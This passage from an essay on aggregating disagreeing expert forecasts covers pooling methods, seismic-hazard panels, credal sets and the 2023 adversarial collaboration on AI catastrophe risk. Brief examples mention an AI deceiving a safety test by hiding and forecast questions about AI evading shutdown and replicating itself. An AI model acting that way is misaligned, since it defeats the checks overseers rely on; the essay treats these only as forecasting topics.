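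AI forecasters probably have a lot of dark uncertainty too. But the Birge method estimates the error of an average and assumes that measurement errors are independent, so its range can be too narrow when experts are divided. Suppose eight experts agree with A and eight with B. The Birge ratio is then 3.4, but averaging 16 forecasts shrinks the error so much that even the scaled 90% range is only about 2038–2046. All 16 experts would consider a date in that range unlikely.

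A linear pool doesn't have this problem, because its variance includes the disagreement between experts and doesn't shrink as more experts join each side. For the 16 measurements of G, its standard deviation is about eight times as large as the Birge method's. That is too wide if the laboratories' errors average out. The pool seems more suitable for AI forecasters, who may be divided because they hold different theories.

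Multiplying the standard deviations also preserves the most confident expert's greater weight in the average. Suppose A's standard deviation is 1 year and B's is 5. The average is then about 2033, and multiplying both standard deviations by the same factor doesn't change it. The alternative, common in medicine, is to add the same extra variance to each expert's own. Adding just enough to explain the 20-year gap makes the weights nearly equal and moves the average to about 2041. Adding variance makes more sense if A's narrow range comes from overconfidence, and multiplying makes more sense if A really knows more.

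Merkatas and colleagues object that both methods penalise every measurement in the same way, including those close to the consensus. Their own model adds more uncertainty to measurements further from the consensus. With only two forecasts, however, there is no consensus from which to measure distance.

### Describing the spread of informed opinion

A reader can try to describe what the whole informed community believes instead of correcting the experts' errors. Earthquake researchers developed a procedure for this after two large studies disagreed about the danger earthquakes posed to American nuclear plants.

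In the 1980s, the US Geological Survey advised that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere along the east coast. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) then each consulted many experts to estimate how often strong shaking would hit nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher, often by a large factor, while the medians differed much less.

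The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, explained that an arithmetic average gives the most weight to the largest numbers when estimates span several orders of magnitude. For example, if four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous earthquake shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it.

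One of Livermore's experts on ground motion had this kind of influence. The US Department of Energy compared the studies in its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992). The comparison, *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992), covers the chance of shaking stronger than a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. At the typical nuclear site, Livermore's median estimate was 1.67 times EPRI's with this expert included, but only 1.06 times without him. So this expert accounted for most of the typical gap, even between the medians.

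DOE recommended using the medians and leaving him out. An earlier draft had included him, on the grounds that a cautious figure would keep engineering assessments stable until researchers had resolved the conflict. A reviewer whose comments DOE printed replied that this raised the design acceleration by about 25–40%, and that engineers build in a little extra caution at every step, which can double or triple the final requirements. People who use an AI risk estimate may also add their own safety margin, so an analyst who widens a range to be safe should tell them.

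Sobel (1994) reports that Livermore later questioned its experts again to improve their estimates of uncertainty. According to the National Research Council, once researchers allowed for how the experts had been questioned, the gap between the averages fell from orders of magnitude to small factors. Much of the conflict was therefore about procedure rather than earthquakes. But in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) thought that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation.

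Budnitz and his coauthors were the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the nuclear regulator, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up to develop better methods. Under the SSHAC guidelines, the most contested questions go to a panel of experts. Advocates explain each model to the panellists, who challenge it. Each panellist then evaluates all the models, including any of their own. Finally, the panellists estimate how belief is distributed across the whole informed community, and a facilitator combines their estimates into one distribution.

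Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of agreement. Experts might all accept the same model, or the same probability distribution. They might agree only that a distribution fairly represents the views of their panel, or those of the wider community. The guidelines aim for the last kind, which is the easiest to reach. At the committee's workshops, experts disagreed about which single model to use, but when they could divide weight among all the models, their weights were very similar.

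This aim also gives the facilitator a principled way to handle an outlier. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity could occur throughout a large region. On a panel of five, that expert's view would normally get a weight of one-fifth, but if only one in a hundred specialists would agree, it should get about one-hundredth. If four panellists put the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% and one, like Yampolskiy, puts it at 99.99%, the linear pool is 21.6% with equal weights and 3.0% if the outlier gets one-hundredth.

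The facilitator should also question anyone whose range is much narrower than the spread of the experts' estimates. In the date case, the facilitator would ask A whether B's whole range deserves a probability of only about one in 3.5 million. A would probably say no and widen their own range. The facilitator should also challenge anyone whose range is far wider than the spread, because if the models were that unreliable, their estimates would be unlikely to fall so close together.

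If the panel decided that 80% of informed people agree with A and 20% with B, the combined 90% range would be about 2027–2054. This is almost as wide as with an even split, but the reader would know that the early date has four times the support. AI surveys can supply rough shares, but these depend on who counts as informed. Economists and AI researchers might give quite different shares.

Regulators still use the SSHAC process. USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) proposed practical improvements after a decade of use but kept the basic approach. A more recent seismic report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refers to updated guidelines from 2018. A model of earthquake sources built with a simpler version of the process was designed to replace both 1980s studies. According to NRC, the model is meant to represent the "center, body, and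 range" of defensible interpretations.

Long use shows that the process is practical, but not that it gives accurate probabilities. A faithful description of what a community believes will include any mistake the whole community makes. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters and experts both gave less than a 10% chance to the gold-level result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. They would probably have made the same error if asked to describe informed opinion.

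### Keeping a set of probabilities

The widest option is to keep every view that the experts' opinions allow. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions a credal set. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (Marchetti and Antonucci, 2018) defines a credal set for a yes-or-no event by a lower and an upper bound on the probability. In the catastrophe case, the bounds are 0.12% and 20%, and the set contains every probability between them.

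This set is the convex hull of the two groups' views, meaning that it contains both views and every weighted average of them. It therefore includes every result that linear pooling could give, whatever the weights. The logarithmic pool of 1.7% is also in the set because it lies between the bounds.

For the two experts' distributions over dates, the smallest interval that contains both 90% ranges is 2027–2057. The convex hull of the distributions is the set of all mixtures of the two, with means from 2032 to 2052. A gives a 99.96% chance that the milestone arrives before 2042 and B gives 0.04%, so the set provides almost no information about that question. But both experts give only a 4.8% chance that it arrives between 2037 and 2047, so every mixture does too, whereas the Birge method gives 38% despite the experts' agreement.

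Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets the bounds as betting prices. The lower probability is the highest price, as a share of the prize, that a person would pay for a bet on the event, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if there is an AI catastrophe, and its holder could still collect. A reader with the range 0.12–20% would buy the ticket for up to $1.20 and sell it for $200 or more. At prices in between, the reader could refuse to do either. Someone with a single credence of 10% would have to buy at any price below $100 and sell at any price above it.

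Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (2018) that a group's opinion need not be a single distribution. They show that the convex hull has several desirable properties that no standard pool has all at once. One is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. If both groups in the catastrophe case see the warning sign that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming, the set becomes 1.2–71% whether the groups update first or the reader updates every member of the set. The convex hull also preserves agreement about total risk when experts disagree about its causes. If two experts both put the total risk at 10% but blame different causes, every distribution in the set puts it at exactly 10%, while the logarithmic pool could lower it to 2.2%.

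Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler defend sets for another reason in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* (2018). They argue that if all the experts consider a piece of evidence irrelevant, any way of resolving their disagreement should treat it as irrelevant too. Averaging can violate this principle. Suppose both groups think that whether an AI solves some benchmark next year is irrelevant to the risk of catastrophe, but the concerned group puts the chance of a solution at 80% and the sceptics put it at 20%. If an AI then solves the benchmark, the linear pool's estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 16%, while the set's bounds stay at 0.12% and 20%.

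This argument is less convincing for a reader who thinks one of the groups is right. The concerned group would have made the better forecast about the benchmark, which is some reason to trust it more, so a higher estimate makes sense. The linear pool is wrong here only if skill at forecasting benchmarks is unrelated to skill at forecasting catastrophe. The results of the 2022 tournament suggest that any link is weak.

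Some methods produce a range that doesn't cover the conflict. Marchetti and Antonucci extend logarithmic pooling to experts who give sets of probabilities instead of single ones. Suppose the sceptics said 0.05–0.5% and the concerned group said 10–35%. A simple version that weights the groups equally and pools the lower and upper bounds separately gives about 0.7–4.9%, which overlaps with neither group's range. The convex hull is 0.05–35%. The pooled set keeps the imprecision within each group but averages away the disagreement between them.

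### Extreme experts and shared evidence

A convex hull gives a single extreme expert a lot of influence. If someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99% joins the two groups, the range becomes 0.12–99.99%. Adding more moderate experts afterwards can't narrow it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the answers ran from 0% to 100%, so their convex hull contains every possible probability.

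Scaling is also vulnerable to outliers. If B's central date were 2152 instead of 2052, the Birge method would give a 90% range of about 1993–2191. Methods that widen the range to cover everyone can't give such an expert almost no weight, as a heavy-tailed model can.

Analysts could narrow the set by being selective about whose views count, either dropping the most extreme tenth of the answers or requiring experts to defend their estimates before a panel, as the SSHAC process does. But this brings back the judgements about credibility that the set was supposed to avoid. In the survey, dropping the lowest and highest 5% of answers still leaves a range of 0% to 70%.

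Shared evidence doesn't narrow a set much either. When all the members agree on what the evidence means, their odds change by the same factor, so in the catastrophe case the upper bound will always have 208 times the odds of the lower one. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely if catastrophe is coming would move the set from 0.12–20% to about 55–99.6%. That change is useful, because the reader would know to be very worried. But if the set includes 0% and 100%, no evidence can move those bounds.

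To narrow the set permanently, the reader has to remove members that predicted the evidence badly. A reader who weights the members can do this gradually by lowering the weights of those members, but a reader who starts with only a set has to choose a cutoff for excluding them, and no cutoff is obviously right.

### Dilation

New evidence can widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation that Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993. Suppose two experts agree that an AI system has a 50% chance of being deceptive, but disagree about a safety test. One thinks deceptive systems fail it 80% of the time and honest ones 20%. The other thinks deceptive systems have learned to hide, so they fail 20% of the time and honest ones 80%. Whether the system passes or fails, one expert's probability that it is deceptive rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%.

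If the system fails, the first expert's credence that it is deceptive rises to 80% and the second's falls to 20%. If it passes, the two figures are reversed. A reader who keeps both views starts at exactly 50% and ends up with a range of 20–80% whatever the result. The reader knows this in advance, so a very cautious reader might even pay to avoid seeing the result, which is strange because the information is free.

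Defenders of sets can reply that the experts' initial agreement hid a disagreement about the test, which only mattered once the result came in. This seems to describe what the reader knows correctly. A reader who gives the two experts equal weight will stay at 50% after either result, and may not notice how much depends on the dispute. The wide range shows what to investigate next. For example, researchers could run the test on systems they had deliberately trained to deceive.

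This doesn't fully remove the problem. A reader who plans for the worst case when deciding whether to release the system could change their decision after seeing the test result, even though neither possible result favours the change. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule for making decisions with a set of probabilities, which is separate from the argument for using a set.

### Which number to act on

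For dates, a wider range is useful because a planner can prepare for both 2030 and 2055. It is less clear how to act on a wider range for the probability of a single event. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe and costs 1% of the loss it would avert. On expected costs alone, it is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is 20%, but not if it is 0.12%. Reporting "0.12–20%" describes the disagreement accurately but doesn't settle whether to buy the precaution.

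Choosing the middle of the range doesn't avoid the difficulty, because widening the range to express uncertainty about the midpoint can also raise the estimate. In log-odds, the midpoint between the two groups is 1.7%, and applying the Birge method on that scale gives a 90% range of about 0.02–58%. If the reader treats this as a normal distribution over what the right credence might be, the credence to use is its mean, which is about 10%, or roughly six times the midpoint. The mean is so much higher because the right credence could be many percentage points above 1.7% but at most 1.7 points below it.

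A range is enough for any decision that comes out the same way at both ends. If the precaution costs less than 0.12% of the loss, both groups should want it, and if it costs more than 20%, neither should. Between those costs, the choice depends on the experts' unresolved disagreement. A single pooled probability would give an answer, but pooled values of 1.7% and 10% would lead to opposite decisions about a precaution that costs 5% of the loss.

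## Keeping the estimates apart and studying the disagreement

Pooling, updating and widening all turn the experts' figures into one belief for the reader. The alternative is to keep the figures separate, ask how each expert thinks the world works, and look for evidence that would change someone's mind.

### The case against combining

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) considered conflicting experts in climate research and argued against averaging their estimates when they hold different models of the world. An average is sensible if experts share a model and disagree only about the size of some quantity in it, but if their models differ, the average may describe a world that none of them believes in. Keith also objected to treating the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that it is true. Nine of ten experts may hold a view because they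 all trained in the same place, which would not make the view 90% likely to be true.

Granger Morgan, who had interviewed climate experts with Keith, took a similar position in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). When experts disagree about the underlying science, Morgan would rather work through the consequences of each view separately and see whether the differences matter.

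In a recent AI example, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected only a few actors to have this ability, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few experts were in between. Brandt and Segal think the two camps probably hold incompatible views of AI development, with one expecting better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which only a few can afford, and the other expecting breakthroughs that make frontier AI small and cheap.

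If "a few" means 4 developers and "dozens" means 60, the average forecast is about 34, which hardly anyone expects. A government that planned for 34 might choose badly in either case, since it could inspect 4 companies closely but would need quite different defences against 60.

The linear pool avoids this mistake because it keeps both possibilities. But it needs a weight for each, and a 54% share of foreign policy experts is weak evidence about the future cost of training AI. Pooling each question separately can also reintroduce the mistake. Suppose A expects AGI early and in few hands, while B expects it late and widely spread. With equal weights, early arrival and wide spread each get 50%. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of AGI that is both early and widely spread, which A and B both consider very unlikely.

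Readers can keep the camps apart and still use the points on which the camps agree. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented, so most of each camp must have expected it.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who share a prior must have equal credences if those credences are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

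Two people can come to agree by sharing only their probabilities, without telling each other what they saw. Suppose someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 4, and Anna and Ben each estimate the probability that it is either a 1 or a 4. Anna learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Say the card is a 1. Anna says 50%. Ben learns nothing from this, because she would say 50% for a high card too. Ben says one-third, so Anna learns that the card isn't a 4. If the card were high, she would now know that it was a 3 and say 0%. She repeats 50% instead, so Ben learns that the card is low and moves to 50% as well.

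The disagreement about catastrophe could come from different priors or bad reasoning, but also from each group suspecting the other of updating badly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of that debate by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, suggests that the groups began with different priors and got little new evidence about AI from talking. It also reports that neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to change its estimates much because of it. The theorem can't show which group had the better prior.

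### Meeting in the middle or standing firm

Philosophers have asked what people should do when an "epistemic peer", someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, disagrees with them. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Conciliationists such as Christensen and Adam Elga think each friend should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. That doesn't support averaging the answers to $44, which is probably wrong whichever friend made the mistake.

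Thomas Kelly and others object that this ignores who did the sum correctly. The bill supports only one answer, and a friend who reasoned well from it is more justified in trusting the result than one who didn't. But a friend who has made a slip usually feels just as sure. Conciliationists can also allow exceptions. If one friend says each share is $450, more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably conclude that something has gone wrong.

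Conciliationism implies that both groups in the catastrophe case should have moved their estimates much closer together, unless they had good reason not to regard each other as peers. Elga thinks people often have such a reason on messy subjects, because those who disagree about one question also disagree about many related ones. On Kelly's view, the group that read the evidence correctly could reasonably keep its estimate. Both groups could reasonably keep theirs if the same evidence allows more than one reasonable credence.

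One sceptic did double their forecast because most people's were higher, but this raised it only to 0.02%. Outside readers have less reason than the participants to stick to their own estimates, since most have not spent weeks on the evidence or formed a careful judgement.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the debate to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk. The 11 sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and the organisers expected the 11 concerned participants to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes",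 questions whose answers would change their minds.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Even this overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the groups' ranges still did not overlap.

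Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, one of which was that the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments. They found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarise the other's case in terms close to the other's own. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

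Different expectations for the years to 2030 did not explain much of the disagreement either. Learning the answer to the best short-term question would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

Expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Many sceptics thought some important tasks would need humans for a long time, or that AI would lack physical abilities.

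The groups were closer on a wider set of harms, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10:

| When AI first causes such harm | Sceptical median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

In the last row, the sceptics' forecasts imply a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned group's imply 40%. The groups' odds differ by a factor of about 1.6 over the thousand years and 6.5 before 2100, compared with 208 for existential catastrophe. So they disagree mostly about whether AI will kill nearly everyone, and how soon. The sceptics' 30% is approximate, because their medians for the three periods add up to about 40%. Anyone's forecasts for the year 3023 also deserve little trust.

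The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that extinction would require a long chain of failures, while concerned participants tended to think that a more intelligent species is dangerous to a less intelligent one and that survival would require a long chain of successes. If a chain has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 3% when extinction requires all five steps and about 97% when survival does.

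The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Some commenters defended this, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if the concerned group's argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. The reply is reasonable, but it is weakened by the fact that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress.

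### How much is a question worth?

Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of a crux in two ways. A question's value of information is the amount that one person expects to learn from its answer. Let U be the catastrophe and C a "yes" to the question. Then

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U)),

where KL(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). This is the expected gain in logarithmic score from forecasting a instead of b when a is the right credence.

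In one example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her risk estimate would be 28% if it does and 15.7% if it doesn't. The two KL terms are 0.0184 and 0.0061, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061 = 0.0104. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.500, so the answer to this question would give Alice about 2% of the most she could learn.

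Alice's two conditional estimates average to 20% when she weights them by how likely each condition is, as they must if she is consistent. By the same rule, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%. One participant worked this out during the debate. They thought there was about a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that it was already too low and raised it tenfold.

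The value of discrimination measures how much closer an answer would bring two people. Their disagreement is the sum of the two KL terms between their estimates a and b, which simplifies to

D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b).

The value of discrimination is D now minus the expected D after a question is answered. Suppose the question is whether AGI will arrive. One person is 99% sure it will and puts the risk at 60% either way. Another gives AGI a 1% chance and puts the risk at 60% with AGI but 0.4% without it, or about 1% overall. D is 2.95 now, and would be 0 if AGI arrived and 3.53 if it didn't. Calculating the expected D requires a single probability for AGI, so even this method of studying disagreement needs a logarithmic pool to choose its questions. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives a probability of 50% here. The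 expected D is then about 1.77, so the question would remove 40% of the disagreement.

The participants suggested about 250 cruxes with the organisers. The table gives the groups' median forecasts for some that resolve by 2030:

| Question | Chance of "yes", sceptical | Chance of "yes", concerned | Risk after "yes", sceptical | Risk after "yes", concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
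| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

The question about evaluators such as METR was the best at bringing the groups together. For the pair of participants with the median result, the gap of 22.7 percentage points would widen to about 30 after a "yes" and narrow to about 19 after a "no". On average, the gap would fall by about one point, and the log-based measure of disagreement would fall by about 5%. The question helps mainly because concerned participants would worry less if years passed without such a finding. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but sceptics thought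 that answer very unlikely.

For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people on their own side would change their minds. The median sceptic would not update at all on whether alignment researchers halve their risk estimates, so resolving that question would probably move the groups further apart. If the researchers don't halve their estimates, concerned participants will become more worried and sceptics will stay where they are.

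Forecasters can disagree about whether an event would signal more or less risk. The groups' forecasts for a year of over 15% world economic growth by 2070 did not overlap, at 0.1–11.2% for sceptics and 15–75% for concerned participants. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people could control powerful AI.

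These measures rely on people predicting their own reactions correctly. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of policy news. Most of the forecasts were also quick. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if AI caused two escalating disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on nearly the same question.

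### Better questions from conditional trees

Perhaps the debate failed to find the best questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. A conditional tree arranges such events in branches, with a new estimate of the risk after each combination of outcomes. The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 questions, and eight forecasters with strong records estimated how each outcome would change their view.

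McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative of the 13 was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It provided 6.3% of the maximum information the forecasters could gain, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

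The popular questions therefore seem to be poor guides to AI risk, although eight forecasters are too few to show how large the difference is. These forecasters were also relatively sceptical, so the ranking may not suit a reader who is more worried about AI. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. Even with over 20 interviews, the best question removed very little of the uncertainty.

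### Answers so far

AI has already met the terms of the mathematics question. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. AI counted as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis qualifies. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Kai Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have also announced a stronger solution to the fluid-flow problem than OpenAI's.

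The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, so the result slightly favours them as forecasters. But it hardly affects the dispute, because after a "yes" the median sceptic expected to move only to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried than after a "no".

The question about dangerous capabilities is harder to settle. A "yes" requires an evaluator to find all three abilities under realistic conditions, so one incident in which an AI resists shutdown would not be enough. A "no" can come only at the end of 2030, although a "yes" could come sooner. Since most of the expected convergence depends on a "no", the best crux is likely to reduce the disagreement mainly at the end of 2030.

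Superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel now give nearly the same date for AGI. This doesn't imply agreement about risk, because the two groups in 2023 disagreed about risk even though both thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers named in the table's fourth question, saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He therefore seems unlikely to halve his estimate, though the other four could still produce a "yes".

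### Does a decision need one number?

An analyst can keep the estimates apart by reporting each view as a scenario, with its assumptions, the best policy if it is true and the evidence that would count against it. A government still has to choose one policy, even when one estimate of the risk is 0.12% and another is 20%, but it needs a combined probability only if the scenarios favour different policies.

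This works well in the date case. Suppose A expects existing methods to be enough and B expects AI to need a breakthrough. The analyst can report both ranges, 2027–2037 and 2047–2057, with those explanations, and a planner can prepare for the early date while keeping later options open. The scenarios can also be checked as the years pass. A gives only a 5% chance of a date after 2037, so if the milestone hasn't arrived by then, a reader who began by giving A and B equal weight should reduce A's weight to about 5%.

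The catastrophe case is harder because no comparable deadline separates the groups and neither figure represents a single model. The sceptics' final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. If the best policy differs between the two scenarios, someone has to decide how seriously to take each one. Reporting the estimates separately leaves that judgement to the decision-makers, who may pick the scenario that suits them. An analyst can discourage this by asking them to state the weight they gave each scenario.

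## When the disagreement changes a decision

Two groups can disagree about the risk of catastrophe by a factor of a hundred and still want the same policy. Whether the gap matters depends on what the policy costs and how large a loss it might prevent.

### A threshold example

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the measure saves pL/10 units on average, so it is worth buying if that saving is above 1, which means p is above 10/L. The table gives the expected saving for the two groups in the catastrophe case and for the two pools of their estimates, 1.7% from averaging log-odds and 10.06% from averaging percentages.

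| Loss L | Probability needed | Sceptics, 0.12% | Logarithmic pool, 1.7% | Linear pool, 10.06% | Concerned group, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.012 | 0.17 | 1.006 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.12 | 1.7 | 10.06 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 | 17 | 100.6 | 200 |

When L is 10,000, all four figures support the measure, so a reader doesn't have to choose between them. The supra-Bayesian results, which ranged from 0.27% to 23%, support it too. Extremising the logarithmic pool away from 50% would lower it to 0.03% and reverse the decision, but there is little reason to extremise here.

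When L is 1,000, the sceptics would reject the measure, but both pooled estimates support adopting it. The agreement between the two pools depends on the weights. A reader who gave the sceptics three-quarters of the weight would get 0.45% from the logarithmic pool and reject the measure.

When L is 100, the measure passes under the linear pool but not under the other. It passes so narrowly that giving the sceptics 51% of the weight instead of 50% would reverse the result. In general, the two groups disagree about the measure when L is between 50 and about 8,300, and the two equally weighted pools give different answers when L is between about 99 and 590.

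If a unit is $1 billion, a catastrophe that destroyed one year of world output (over $100 trillion) would cost more than 100,000 units, and both groups' medians would easily justify the measure. The dispute matters more for very expensive policies. If removing a tenth of the risk cost $1 trillion, L would be only a little over 100, and the two pools would lead to opposite decisions. Extinction would cost far more than a year's output, but how much more depends largely on how one values the people who would otherwise have lived in the future.

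### What the example leaves out

The effect of a measure may be as hard to estimate as the risk. If a measure removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, every threshold would be ten times higher. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated that harm would be less severe with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it than under business as usual. Policymakers need this kind of comparison as much as they need a probability of doom.

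A measure's cost includes its side effects. If a restriction on AI also delayed new medicines, and that harm amounted to 2 units, the total would rise from 1 unit to 3 and the thresholds would triple. When L is 1,000, the linear pool would still justify the measure, but the logarithmic pool no longer would.

Some measures raise other risks, and a larger L may not justify them. Suppose the measure leaves less careful developers in the lead, which adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of another, equally large catastrophe. On the sceptics' figure, the measure removes only 0.012 points of the original risk, so it increases the overall risk however large L is. On the logarithmic pool's figure, it removes 0.17 points and is still worthwhile when L is 10,000. The agreement in the last row of the table therefore depends on the measure not raising other risks.

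Agreeing that a measure is worth its cost also doesn't settle whether to fund it first. Suppose a government has only 1 unit left to spend and could use it on a vaccine programme that saves 10 units. When L is 10,000, the AI measure saves 1.2 units on the sceptics' figure and 17 on the logarithmic pool's, so the choice of estimate determines which of the two to fund.

Finally, the government might be able to wait. Suppose it thinks each group is equally likely to be right, and that a year of research would reveal which. When L is 100, buying now gains only 0.006 units on average. Waiting, then buying only if the concerned group is right, gains an average of 0.5 units minus the value of any protection lost during the delay. Waiting is therefore better if the delay loses less than about half of the measure's benefit. When L is 1,000, that threshold falls to about 4%.

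These figures flatter waiting, because the 2023 adversarial collaboration found no question whose answer was likely to settle the dispute even by 2030.

### Rules for acting on a set of probabilities

A reader may prefer to keep the whole range from 0.12% to 20% instead of pooling it. Each option then has a range of expected values, so the reader needs a further rule to choose between them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss three such rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three agree with ordinary expected value when there is only one probability.

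Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules using a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. Four of the options are enough to show how the rules differ:

| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
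| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| Hedged bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

A reader who uses worst-case expected value picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is the sure payment. A weighted average of the worst and best cases can give a different answer. With equal weights, the hedged bet has the highest average, 2.49.

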